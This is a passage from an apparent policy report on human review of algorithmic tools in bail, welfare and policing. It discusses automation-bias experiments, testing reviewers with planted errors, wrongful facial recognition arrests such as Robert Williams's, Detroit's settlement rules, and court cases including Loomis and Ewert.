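
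Random selection solves a problem that affects most research on bail. If a judge sets cash bail for a man and he stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have offended on a signature bond. But two large groups of defendants formed by chance contain about the same share of people who would. Suppose that share is 25 in every 100. If judges give signature bonds to 15 of those 25 without the score and to 12 with it, they must have set cash bail for 10 without the score and 13 with it. Researchers can therefore work out whether judges made fewer mistakes with the score or without it, without knowing what any particular detainee would have done.

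*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. The researchers could calculate the score's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge had not seen it.

| | Judge decided differently when the score recommended a signature bond | Judge decided differently when the score recommended cash bail |
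|---|---|---|
| Judge had not seen the score | 89 of 599 cases (15%) | 195 of 344 cases (57%) |
| Judge had seen the score | 70 of 613 cases (11%) | 162 of 335 cases (48%) |

In Dane County, judges who saw the score agreed with it slightly more often than those who did not, but they still rejected almost half of its recommendations for cash bail. They were right to be sceptical, because following the score automatically would have led to more cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The judges did better than the score alone, but those who saw it made about as many mistakes as those who did not. In the Green and Chen experiment, by contrast, people who saw a score did better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone.

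The final results were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28% of people committed a new crime when the court had the score and 27% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score also made no detectable difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. It did change decisions, however. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the court had the score, compared with 58% when it did not.

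Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why these decisions had so little effect. The score didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people very well in Dane County. Cash bail also seemed to deter hardly anyone, since they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The trial is good evidence that adding this score to this decision achieved little, but weaker evidence about human review in general, because even a perfect reviewer could not have done much with a poor score and a decision that rarely changes the outcome.

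### Following advice that fits a stereotype

The best-known experiments on selective adherence come from the Netherlands. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people trusted machines more than experts, they should have followed the prediction more often when told it came from an algorithm, even when other information contradicted it.

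Participants were no more likely to follow advice from a computer than from a person in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. But those in the second experiment were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. This suggests that the problem is less that people trust computers than that they accept any advice that confirms what they already believe.

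The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no automation bias and no selective adherence. But it took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials unusually alert to discrimination. Nobody knows how long this effect lasts, or whether it would appear in a country without a scandal. The experiments also measured only whether the label "algorithm" makes people more compliant, and officials who trust software no more than a colleague can still miss its errors.

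### Experiments since 2025

The European Commission's research centre ran one of the largest recent experiments, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and bank lending. According to the EDPS, some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one without that aim. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, so they were not filtering out discrimination. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Officials in public agencies may do the same if managers praise them for the money they recover.

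Management can also stop reviewers from using powers they formally have. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much help each unemployed person should get. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides. Few experiments reproduce these pressures, so experimental results may overestimate how well the same people would catch errors at work.

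The 2026 experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* had more encouraging results. People at the United States Military Academy had better calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. The paper recommends training in decision-making and in AI. This seems sensible, but people who choose and get into a military academy differ from the public in many ways besides training, so a police force could not assume that a two-day course would produce the same result.

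Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has had modest effects on judges at most, with little sign that judges rely on it too heavily. Judges do a very different job from the officers in the London trials, which may explain why the results appear to conflict. Judges are used to disagreeing with their advisers, and predicting crime is part of their normal work. An officer comparing two similar faces on a screen has seconds to decide and may assume that the software is better at the task. In Spain, an external audit found that police followed 95% of the recommendations of VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. That is far above the rates for American judges, but it doesn't measure how many of the recommendations were wrong.

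Little research has tested language models, the technology behind chatbots, on these decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a model from Meta, the facts that the Dane County score uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It was harsher than the judges and set unnecessary bail more often. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and today's models are far more capable, so the result may not apply to them. The model also decided alone, and no published trial seems to have tested officials reviewing a language model's advice on arrest, bail or benefits yet.

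Such a trial would be useful because language models give fluent reasons for their answers, and reasons can make bad advice more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians used software to help them choose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. A police officer may find it harder to disagree with a well-written paragraph on why a suspect is dangerous than with a number alone.

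### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and found that they rarely included evidence that people can do this. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people can't. He argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm.

The first problem with relying on human review is that it makes faulty tools look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, but let judges consider it at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is pointless if it changes no sentences and needs to be accurate if it does. He thinks the court should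 have decided whether the tool was good enough instead of leaving each judge to correct it.

Human review also shifts blame to front-line staff. Senior officials can take credit for a tool when it works and discipline the person using it when it fails. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but he had not chosen the software or decided to use it in a city where most residents are black.

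Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it at all and show through experiments that people can oversee it and make better decisions with it. He suggests testing members of the public first, because this is quick and cheap, and then the officials who would use the tool. The agency would publish the results and need approval from the public or an elected body, such as a city council. After adoption, it would have to keep monitoring the officials' decisions.

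Green was writing before most of the trials described here had reported their final results, and those trials don't show that reviewers always fail. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided many of the score's unnecessary recommendations for bail. But his proposal depends only on the results being unpredictable, and they are. Nobody could have predicted from a policy's wording that those judges would reject half of the score's harsher recommendations while London officers would accept most of the alerts they were shown, which were mainly false.

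A more practical objection is that the experiments might be a poor guide to real work, because members of the public in an online study do not have a queue of cases or a sergeant watching them. An agency could pass Green's test in the laboratory and then give its staff a tenth of the time participants had, so it would also need to test staff during their normal work.

### Context, mercy and accountability

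One reply to Green is that review is worth having even if it catches few errors. A reviewer may have information that the software lacks, for example that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital. The reviewer can also decide that a correct output should have no consequences, as Virginia's judges did for young offenders. And someone who has been detained can ask an officer to explain himself, complain about him or question him in court.

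Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a study by Angelova and colleagues (2025) in which some of 62 American bail judges made better decisions than an algorithm. The successful judges seemed to use relevant details outside the algorithm's data, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges also used extra details, but these were poor predictors of misconduct. For example, they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict it.

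Green accepts that discretion is valuable, and he does not want algorithms to decide alone. He argues that if a decision calls for a lot of judgement, the agency should have a person make it and add an algorithm only if research shows a benefit. This is reasonable, but it does not fully answer the argument from mercy. A judge's mercy may be worth having even if it makes her predictions less accurate, and no accuracy test can measure its worth.

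The reply about accountability is weaker than it looks, because a named officer, though easier to question than software, can only answer for his own part. If his managers gave him 18 seconds for each case, they should answer for the errors he had no time to catch. An agency that defends its reviewers as a source of context and mercy also needs to know whether they have time to provide either. It could start by measuring how many factual errors they catch.

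### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports already test their staff this way. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments, then shows the operator whether she spotted them. The EDPS recommends it to keep people attentive. An agency could use the same idea to measure how well its officials review an AI system.

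The agency would first prepare cases with known answers. For benefit fraud, some could be invented claims that the software has wrongly flagged, perhaps because it matched the claimant to the income of someone with the same name. Others would be correctly flagged, so that the agency could also measure how often reviewers wrongly override the software. Two experienced investigators should independently reach the same answer for each case. The agency would then mix the cases into the ordinary queue, and a supervisor would make sure that none led to a letter or a payment.

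Officials should know that tests take place but not which files are tests. The planted errors should be fairly rare. If the software is normally wrong in one flag out of ten and half of the test files are wrong, officials will notice the change and become more careful than usual.

This example uses invented numbers. A welfare agency's officials normally review 60 flags an hour. For three months, the agency randomly assigns some days to this pace and others to 12 flags an hour. At each pace, it plants 200 wrong flags and 200 correct ones among thousands of real cases. At each pace, it also plants 200 unflagged files that otherwise match the wrongly flagged ones among claims that officials check routinely.

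| Pace | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Matching files cleared when there was no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 an hour | 160 of 200 (80%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| 60 an hour | 70 of 200 (35%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

The last column separates automation bias from ordinary difficulty. At 12 cases an hour, officials cleared 90% of innocent claimants when there was no flag and 80% when there was one, so the flag misled them in about one case in ten. At 60 an hour, the gap was 50 percentage points. Officials in a hurry mostly accepted what was in the file, so they often treated a flag as a sign of fraud even when the claimant was innocent.

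The agency can use these rates to estimate what happens to real claimants. Suppose 100 of 1,000 real flags are wrong. At 60 flags an hour, officials would reject 35 of the wrong flags and suspend 65 innocent people's payments. They would also reject 45 of the 900 correct flags. At 12 an hour, they would suspend 20 innocent people's payments and reject 90 correct flags. The slower pace would therefore spare 45 innocent people but miss 45 more frauds. It would take 83 hours instead of 17, which is about an hour and a half of extra staff time for each innocent person spared.

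Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a suspension does and how much money the frauds involve. The agency should decide what detection rate it needs before it sees the results, because otherwise it will be tempted to call any result acceptable. The agency's usual statistics would not have revealed the problem, because officials would have approved 83% of real flags at the slower pace and 92% at the faster one. That difference looks small, even though the faster pace wrongly penalises more than three times as many people.

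Small tests give imprecise results. With 200 wrong flags, a detection rate of 80% is accurate to within about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more if a few officials handled most of the files. With only 20, the margin is about 18 points. Testing for selective adherence requires an even larger sample. The agency could give half of the planted claimants names that suggest an immigrant background and leave the files otherwise identical. If officials at the slower pace caught 85 of 100 wrong flags for one group and 75 of 100 for the other, the difference could still be due to chance.

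The agency can also compare ways of helping its staff. It could ask them to record their own view before they see the flag, which Green thinks is promising. When the software is unsure, it could warn them or hide the prediction. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, prefer the warning on legal grounds, because software is often less certain about minority groups and hiding its predictions would give them a different procedure from everyone else. But they are unsure whether warnings improve decisions, so an agency would have to test them.

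Planting errors to test reviewers suits some tools better than others. For retrospective facial recognition, the police could plant pairs of photographs showing different people who look alike. For live systems, they could add people who resemble volunteers to the watchlist and ask the volunteers to walk past the cameras, with a supervisor ready to step in before a stop went too far. A risk score has no correct answer to check against, but the police can still test whether officers notice a mistake in the data behind it, such as someone else's burglary conviction.

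## Setting what officers must do between an alert and an arrest

Officers must decide what to do when a match looks wrong. Even when it looks right, they still need a legal ground before searching or arresting anyone. In London, officers kept questioning Shaun Thompson after they began to doubt that he was the man they wanted. In Detroit, police arrested a man for theft after a search of stored photographs, although nobody had seen him at the scene.

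### What a match can justify

A match is a lead because it shows only that two faces look alike. Every facial recognition report from Detroit's police must carry a warning that any result "will always be false" when the suspect has no photo in the database. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, which is national guidance for British forces, calls an alert a "possible match".

How much an officer needs beyond the match depends on what she wants to do. The table gives the main rules in England and Wales.

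| What the officer does | What the law requires | What a match contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to someone | Nothing, but the person can refuse to answer and walk away | A reason to start the conversation |
| Searches someone for drugs, stolen goods or a weapon | Reasonable grounds to suspect that she will find them | Very little, because a face does not show what is in a pocket |
| Arrests someone for an offence without a warrant | Reasonable grounds to suspect the person of the offence, and to believe that the arrest is necessary | Some evidence that this is the suspect |
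| Arrests someone on a court's warrant | That this is the person the warrant names | Some evidence that this is the person |

The police have no general power to hold someone just to find out who he is. The official code on arrest, which the Metropolitan Police quote in a reply to an information request, also tells officers to consider whether "other, less intrusive means" would do. In the United States, officers who have enough suspicion for a brief stop also need a reason to think the person is armed before patting him down.

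A match carries much more weight in a retrospective search than in a live one. With live facial recognition, the police normally already have reasons for wanting a particular person, and they need to establish only whether the passer-by is that person. A passport, a date of birth or a missing tattoo can settle this in minutes. In a retrospective search, the detective may have a picture of an unknown thief, and the match may be the only evidence connecting anyone to the theft. The man it identifies can't clear himself by proving his name. He has to show that he was somewhere else at the time of the theft, perhaps a year earlier.

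### London's rules for acting on an alert

Under the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy, specially trained engagement officers compare the two images behind each alert and decide whether the match is "viable". They have to consider what might have caused a false alert, including the lighting, the system and the person's own appearance. Holgate and Farbey, who upheld other parts of the policy in 2026, quote its rules on what happens next:

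- An alert must not lead automatically to officers approaching the person.
- The general expectation is nevertheless that they will approach, once they have assessed the match and any risk, such as a weapon.
- An alert on its own should not be taken as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention.
- Officers should make enough further enquiries to satisfy themselves that they have those grounds.
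- If someone is "non-compliant" and an officer honestly believes she must arrest or detain him before making further checks, she should make them as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards.

The first two rules are in tension, but they are compatible as long as officers who approach someone only talk to him. That person can find it hard to tell whether he is being detained, and few people facing two officers and a police van will feel free to walk away. A force that relies on this distinction should have its officers say early on that the person can leave, if he can.

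The exception for non-compliant people is the weakest part. It makes sense for a man who runs or reaches for a knife. But someone who politely refuses to give his name is also not complying, and if he is free to refuse, his refusal should not help to justify detaining him. The reference to an honest belief also sets a looser standard than the law, which requires reasonable grounds for an arrest. A policy cannot lower that legal standard, so officers who relied on the wording alone could make unlawful arrests.

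London's figures provide limited evidence of how often the first check stops a mistake. Of the city's 12 false alerts between January and October 2025, four led to no police contact with the person, and officers approached the other eight. Officers may have lost some of those four people in the crowd rather than deliberately rejecting the alerts, so their assessment of the images caught at most a third of the errors. The sample is very small, and false alerts that pass a high threshold probably involve people who look very much like someone on the list. In such cases, what officers do after reaching the person matters more than the comparison on the screen.

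### How the stop of Shaun Thompson unfolded

An earlier policy was in force when the system matched Thompson with his brother in February 2024. The police stopped Thompson while looking for his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail after allegedly attacking Thompson.

Despite their doubts, the officers questioned him, asked for proof of identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. He showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, which confirmed who he was. The officers ended the encounter after checking information about his brother on the Police National Computer, the shared database of police records.

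The first comparison is hard to fault. The brothers look alike, and an officer with two pictures and a few seconds could reasonably have decided to go and talk to Thompson. Review failed later, when the officers had him in front of them and doubted the match. Their doubt should have changed what they did. They could have checked his brother's record immediately, which required nothing from Thompson and seems to have helped settle the matter in the end. Instead they asked Thompson to remove the doubt, first with answers and documents and then with his fingerprints.

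The threat of arrest made this worse. Officers in England can take fingerprints in the street without consent only if they reasonably suspect the person of an offence and either don't know the person's name or have reason to disbelieve the one given. The more the officers doubted that Thompson was his brother, the weaker their suspicion was. In the officers' defence, they could doubt the match without ruling it out, and a wanted man might well claim to be his own brother. That possibility would justify a quick check of the record, but it is a poor reason to threaten someone who had given them no other grounds for suspicion.

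No court has decided whether the stop was lawful. Thompson's original claim challenged the old policy, and he withdrew it in a settlement agreed in December 2024, under which the force paid him an undisclosed sum. The later ruling concerned the new policy's rules on watchlists and locations. That policy would probably still have led officers to approach him. Its statement that an alert alone does not justify detention would have given him a stronger complaint about what followed, but the statement does not tell officers when they must let someone go.

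### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A facial recognition search using the shop's security video wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photo as a likely match, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. A detective put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not been in the shop during the theft. She picked Williams, and the detective used her identification to get an arrest warrant.

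Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 at his home in Farmington Hills, in front of his wife and two children, and held him for about 30 hours. Detroit's police chief called the arrest "sloppy" work, and the prosecutor later dropped the case. Williams sued, and his lawyers included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving important facts out of the warrant application. If so, the magistrate's approval added little protection, because she could not ask about facts she had not been told.

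When the case ended in 2024, the ACLU knew of three people whom Detroit police had wrongfully arrested after facial recognition searches, all of them Black, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. The most recent arrest was in February 2023, when officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking while she was eight months pregnant. This time, the witness who had picked her out of a photo line-up was the robbed man, who had seen the offender.

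By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, because people often never learn that the police used the software, and some may plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail. That April, police in New York arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up. The victim had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams, whose phone location data placed him about 12 miles away. The police could easily have compared his height with her description before arresting him.

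### Why the line-up repeats the search

In all the cases just described, the police treated the witness's choice as a second piece of evidence, though it was closer to a repeat of the first. The software searches a huge number of photographs for the face that looks most like the offender. A witness then does the same with six photographs, one of them the software's match. If that match is an innocent lookalike, the same resemblance will mislead the witness. The other five people only have to fit a general description, such as a heavily built Black man in his forties, so the lookalike will often be the best match on the page. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls such a line-up "rigged" and blames it for every known wrongful arrest with this technology in Detroit.

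A line-up is weaker evidence when facial recognition produced the suspect, because the software picks people who look like the offender. Suppose, using invented numbers, that detectives get 100 leads from facial recognition, half of them correct, and put each person in a line-up. Witnesses pick out 70% of the guilty people, or 35. If the 50 innocent people had come under suspicion for some reason unrelated to their looks, witnesses might pick 10% of them, or five, and 88% of those picked would be guilty. But the software chose these 50 for their looks, so witnesses might pick half of them, or 25, and only 58% of those picked would be guilty. A detective who treats the line-up as independent evidence will believe his case is far stronger than it is.

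Better line-up procedures cannot fully solve this. An officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect can't give the witness a hint, and a witness who sees the photographs one at a time is less likely to compare them and choose the closest. Both procedures are worth using, but the lookalike will still resemble the offender. Using a different photograph of the lookalike does not help much either.

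Independent evidence has to come from something other than the face. Phone records placing the suspect near the shop, their fingerprint on the display case, the stolen watches in their flat or their car on a nearby camera would all count, because looking like the thief does not make a person more likely to have been there. Evidence against the match should count too, including an alibi, a difference in height or an advanced pregnancy.

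### Detroit's rules since 2024

Williams settled his case in June 2024 for $300,000 and a set of binding rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) reproduces. They cover each stage from the search to the arrest:

1. A detective can request a search only with a still image, and only for a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. There must be reasonable suspicion that the search will help the investigation.
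2. The unit that runs searches has to refuse if the image is not good enough, or if there is no reasonable suspicion that the person in it had a role in the crime.
3. If an examiner finds a possible match, at least one other examiner and a supervisor must agree and sign.
4. The report must include the original image and any edited version, list anything that makes the result less reliable, and give the dates of every photo of the matched person in the database.
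5. Before showing a photo line-up to a witness, a supervisor must make sure that other reliable evidence points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the offender in person, and nobody may tell the witness about the facial recognition search.
6. The police cannot arrest anyone, or ask for a warrant, on the basis of a match plus a line-up. They need further independent and reliable evidence.
7. Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or the warrant request in writing, and the detective must attach the facial recognition report to the request.

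The photo dates can help an examiner assess a match. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the software picked out only an old one, the examiner should ask why it did not pick out the five recent ones. Attaching the report to the warrant request addresses the problem Williams alleged, because a judge can now see that the case began with a facial recognition search. Prosecutors must also get the report, which matters for disclosure to the defence.

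Under these rules the police could not have run the search that led to Williams, because shoplifting is not on the list. Woodruff's case is a better test, because carjacking is serious enough to allow a search. Two examiners and a supervisor might well have agreed that she looked like the woman in the picture, but the rules would have protected her at the next step by requiring other evidence before a line-up. The Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that they had introduced three sign-offs after arresting Williams. If those were in place by 2023, they did not prevent Woodruff's arrest, probably because extra reviewers can judge whether two faces look alike but not whether the woman was at the scene. The department changed its line-up rules after her arrest, according to *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, from the Michigan political news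 service MIRS.

The rules are unusually enforceable for a police policy. Breaking them counts as major misconduct, for which the penalty is dismissal. Until June 2028, the federal court can enforce the agreement and the department may not propose weakening the protections. But the rules bind only Detroit's police. Roughly 580 agencies and their subdivisions have desktop access to the state photo database that Detroit searches, according to the digital rights group EFF.

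Results are harder to judge than the rules. The settlement gave the department 180 days to audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The department must also give its civilian board weekly figures on searches, the crimes involved and the leads produced. Those figures show how often the police search, but not how often a lead identifies the wrong person. The department could easily add that number, since detectives already know when they have ruled someone out.

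Some states have passed laws on the same point. Since October 2024, Maryland has barred police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause. Such a rule does little good if police can count a line-up that includes the matched person as the other evidence, so Detroit's more explicit wording is the better model.

### Searches that an officer starts on a phone

With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a phone to photograph someone in front of her and compares the picture with a police database. The London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026) records that in February 2026 London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, first disclosed plans for a trial, in answer to questions from assembly member Zoë Garbett. At the time, the Metropolitan Police still stated on its website that it did not use the technology. The trial's budget was about £763,000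 for around 100 devices.

The six-month trial was under way by 20 November 2026, when Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that 100 officers could now scan people's faces without their consent. The officers can search a million custody images, according to *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), a Crow's Nest newsletter summarising a report in The Independent. The Metropolitan Police allow only a small number of trained frontline and custody staff to use the technology, either to identify a person "for a law enforcement purpose" or to assess whether a detainee is a danger to himself or others.

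Khan argued, according to Computer Weekly, that with the phones officers could check the details of someone they had stopped without arresting him and taking him to a police station. This would benefit some people, since a minute in front of a camera is much less intrusive than hours in custody. But the search can confirm a person's identity only if his picture is in the database, so the people most likely to avoid a trip to the station are those who already have a custody photograph. Someone the police have never arrested will normally produce no match, which neither supports nor contradicts the name he has given.

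A large database also produces more wrong matches. The National Physical Laboratory found one wrong match in 6,000 people for a watchlist of 10,000. If errors grow in proportion to the number of images, the rate for a million images would be about one in 60. The real rate is probably much lower, because a close-up photograph is clearer than a frame from a street camera and the police can set a stricter threshold. Officers should still not treat a match on the phone as confirmation of an earlier alert. If they had photographed Thompson at London Bridge, the software might have matched him to his brother again.

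The bigger change is that one officer with a phone chooses the person and runs the search within a minute or so. A live deployment needs a senior officer's written authorisation, and a retrospective search in London starts with a form on which the user must state the permitted purpose. The phone search resembles the power to search on a hunch in *Gillan*, and "a law enforcement purpose" is about as vague as the condition that failed in the South Wales case. Much therefore depends on how tightly the force's detailed policy defines when an officer may run a search.

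Requiring a commander's approval for every search an officer runs on a phone would remove most of the benefit, so other controls are needed. The officer should have a specific reason to establish the person's identity before taking out the phone, and should normally ask for a name first. The app could block the search until she enters that reason. It should record every search, including those with no result, because an officer who photographs 40 teenagers in a park and gets no matches has still intruded on all of them. Her supervisor could then compare a sample of searches with body-worn video each week. These checks come too late to protect people who have already been photographed, but they give officers who know about them a reason to be careful.

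Since about May 2025, US immigration agents have used an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. According to an internal government document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people could not decline a scan and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees homeland security, said officials had described a match as a "definitive" finding on someone's immigration status, which agents could prefer to a birth certificate. If agents do work this way, they reverse the usual rule that a match must be tested against other evidence. Detroit bans its officers from using facial recognition on mobile devices or to assess immigration status.

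### From match to arrest in six steps

The London and Detroit rules, and the cases that went wrong, suggest an order of work that a force could write into its own policy:

1. Check the image before searching. If the face is blurred, dark, partly covered or turned away, do not search. For a live alert, check the watchlist photo's age and quality when compiling the list, because there will be no time to do it in the street.
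2. Have a second trained person compare the faces without knowing what the first one concluded. They should look for differences as well as similarities, and either of them should be able to end the matter.
3. Look for evidence that does not depend on the face. After a live alert, start with records the police already hold, such as the wanted person's height, scars and date of birth, before asking the passer-by for anything. After a retrospective match, find something that puts the person at the scene, and check for anything that rules him out. Do not hold a line-up until this is done.
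4. Get a supervisor's approval for the arrest. She should see the original image and the evidence against the match, and write down which evidence would remain if the match had never existed. If that evidence could not support an arrest, she should refuse.
5. Record the result, the reasons and the times, even if nothing comes of the match. Count the people whom officers approached and then ruled out.
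6. Let the person go if the doubt remains. Officers should explain why they stopped him and how to complain, and should not ask for fingerprints to settle a doubt that their own records could settle.

In an emergency, the order of the steps has to change. If the system flags a man as wanted for a shooting and an officer sees what looks like a gun, she may have to detain him first and carry out the second and third steps afterwards. The apparent gun gives her a reason to detain him that the match alone would not. A detective investigating a theft from 15 months ago faces no such emergency and must carry out both steps first.

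The last step will sometimes let a guilty person walk away, and a force should accept this openly when it adopts the rule. The loss is usually smaller than it seems, because the police still know whom they want after a live alert and can look for him again, while after a retrospective match they know the suspect's name and can keep investigating without arresting him.

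## Giving people reasons and a way to challenge the result

Someone whom officers stop by mistake and release after ten minutes may need only an explanation and the address of a complaints office. Someone who is in jail because of a match, or repaying a debt that software calculated, needs more:

1. to know that the authorities used a tool;
2. to see the data about them and the reasons for the result;
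3. to reach a person who can reverse the decision;
4. to have the harm suspended while they argue, and repaired if they win.

If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. A defendant cannot question a facial recognition match he has never heard of. Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops* cites a Washington Post investigation which found that police departments across the United States had obscured their use of the technology. An appeal that takes three years does not help a family that needs the suspended benefit to pay this month's rent.

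### A secret score with warnings

Eric Loomis saw the risk scores used at his sentencing, but he could not find out how the tool had produced them. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) recounts, the trial judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge cited them anyway when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

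The company behind COMPAS treated how it weighted each factor as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and that the secrecy kept him from checking it. The Supreme Court replied that he had seen the same report as the trial judge, and could correct any mistakes in it or argue that other facts made the scores misleading. The report listed 21 questions and his answers, including that the police had arrested him 12 times.

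This deals with only part of his complaint. Suppose the report had listed 12 arrests when the true number was nine. Loomis could have pointed this out, but neither he nor the judge could have known how far his score should then fall, if at all. If all the answers were right, he could not show that the model gave too much weight to one of them. His expert testified that the trial court did not even know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

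The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required future reports to warn judges that the company has kept the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. A judge who reads these warnings knows that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction for a particular defendant. She therefore has little basis for doing anything between ignoring the score and trusting it. In a law journal note, *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argues that the court failed to protect due process.

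In the court's defence, sentencing has always involved reasoning that nobody can inspect. The Supreme Court judges worried about decisions based on intuition, and a judge's hunch about who will reoffend may be worse than COMPAS. But a judge has to state her reasons, and a lawyer can dispute them. If she says a man is dangerous because he has no job, his lawyer can produce an employment contract. A high-risk rating from software is much harder for the lawyer to dispute.

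### Making the agency check its tools

Two years later, Canada's highest court dealt with untested tools differently. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected to five tests that the federal prison service used to estimate his risk of reoffending. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results could affect a prisoner's security classification, parole and escorted leave. The developers had tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

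In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong. The judges faulted the service because it had known for years of concerns about using its risk assessment tools on Indigenous prisoners, yet continued to use them without checking their accuracy. The Court's *Case in Brief* (2018), a summary for the public, says the prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates.

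This leaves the testing to the prison service, which already has most of the records needed. A prisoner cannot follow thousands of other prisoners after their release to see who reoffends. A researcher can validate a tool without seeing its weights, by comparing its scores with what people later did. Wisconsin had a similar gap in its evidence, and its Supreme Court told judges about it without requiring the state to fill it.

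Validation would not have solved all of Loomis's problems, though, because a tool can be accurate for a group and still badly wrong about one person in it. That person needs to see the reasons for his own score.

The Canadian ruling also has limits. The judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and based the ruling on a statute about federal prisons, so it does not automatically bind the police. They declared that the prison service had broken the law but did not reopen past decisions about him. The ruling came 18 years after his first complaint. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada*, the service said in 2005 that it would review its tools, two courts relied on this when they dismissed his case in 2007, and the service never completed the research.

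### What a defendant can learn about a facial recognition search

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with a pistol. *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), from the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division, describes how the police found a suspect. New Jersey's own facial recognition analysts found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police, who suggested Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him out of photo line-ups. One of them had not been there during the robbery, but when she saw the video she thought she recognised the robber from an earlier visit.

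Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the name of the software, its source code and error rates, any edits to the robber's picture, and the qualifications of the analyst. Prosecutors supplied two of them, the matched photo with its score and a list of the top ten candidates. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the software had only produced a photograph and that the case rested on the witnesses.

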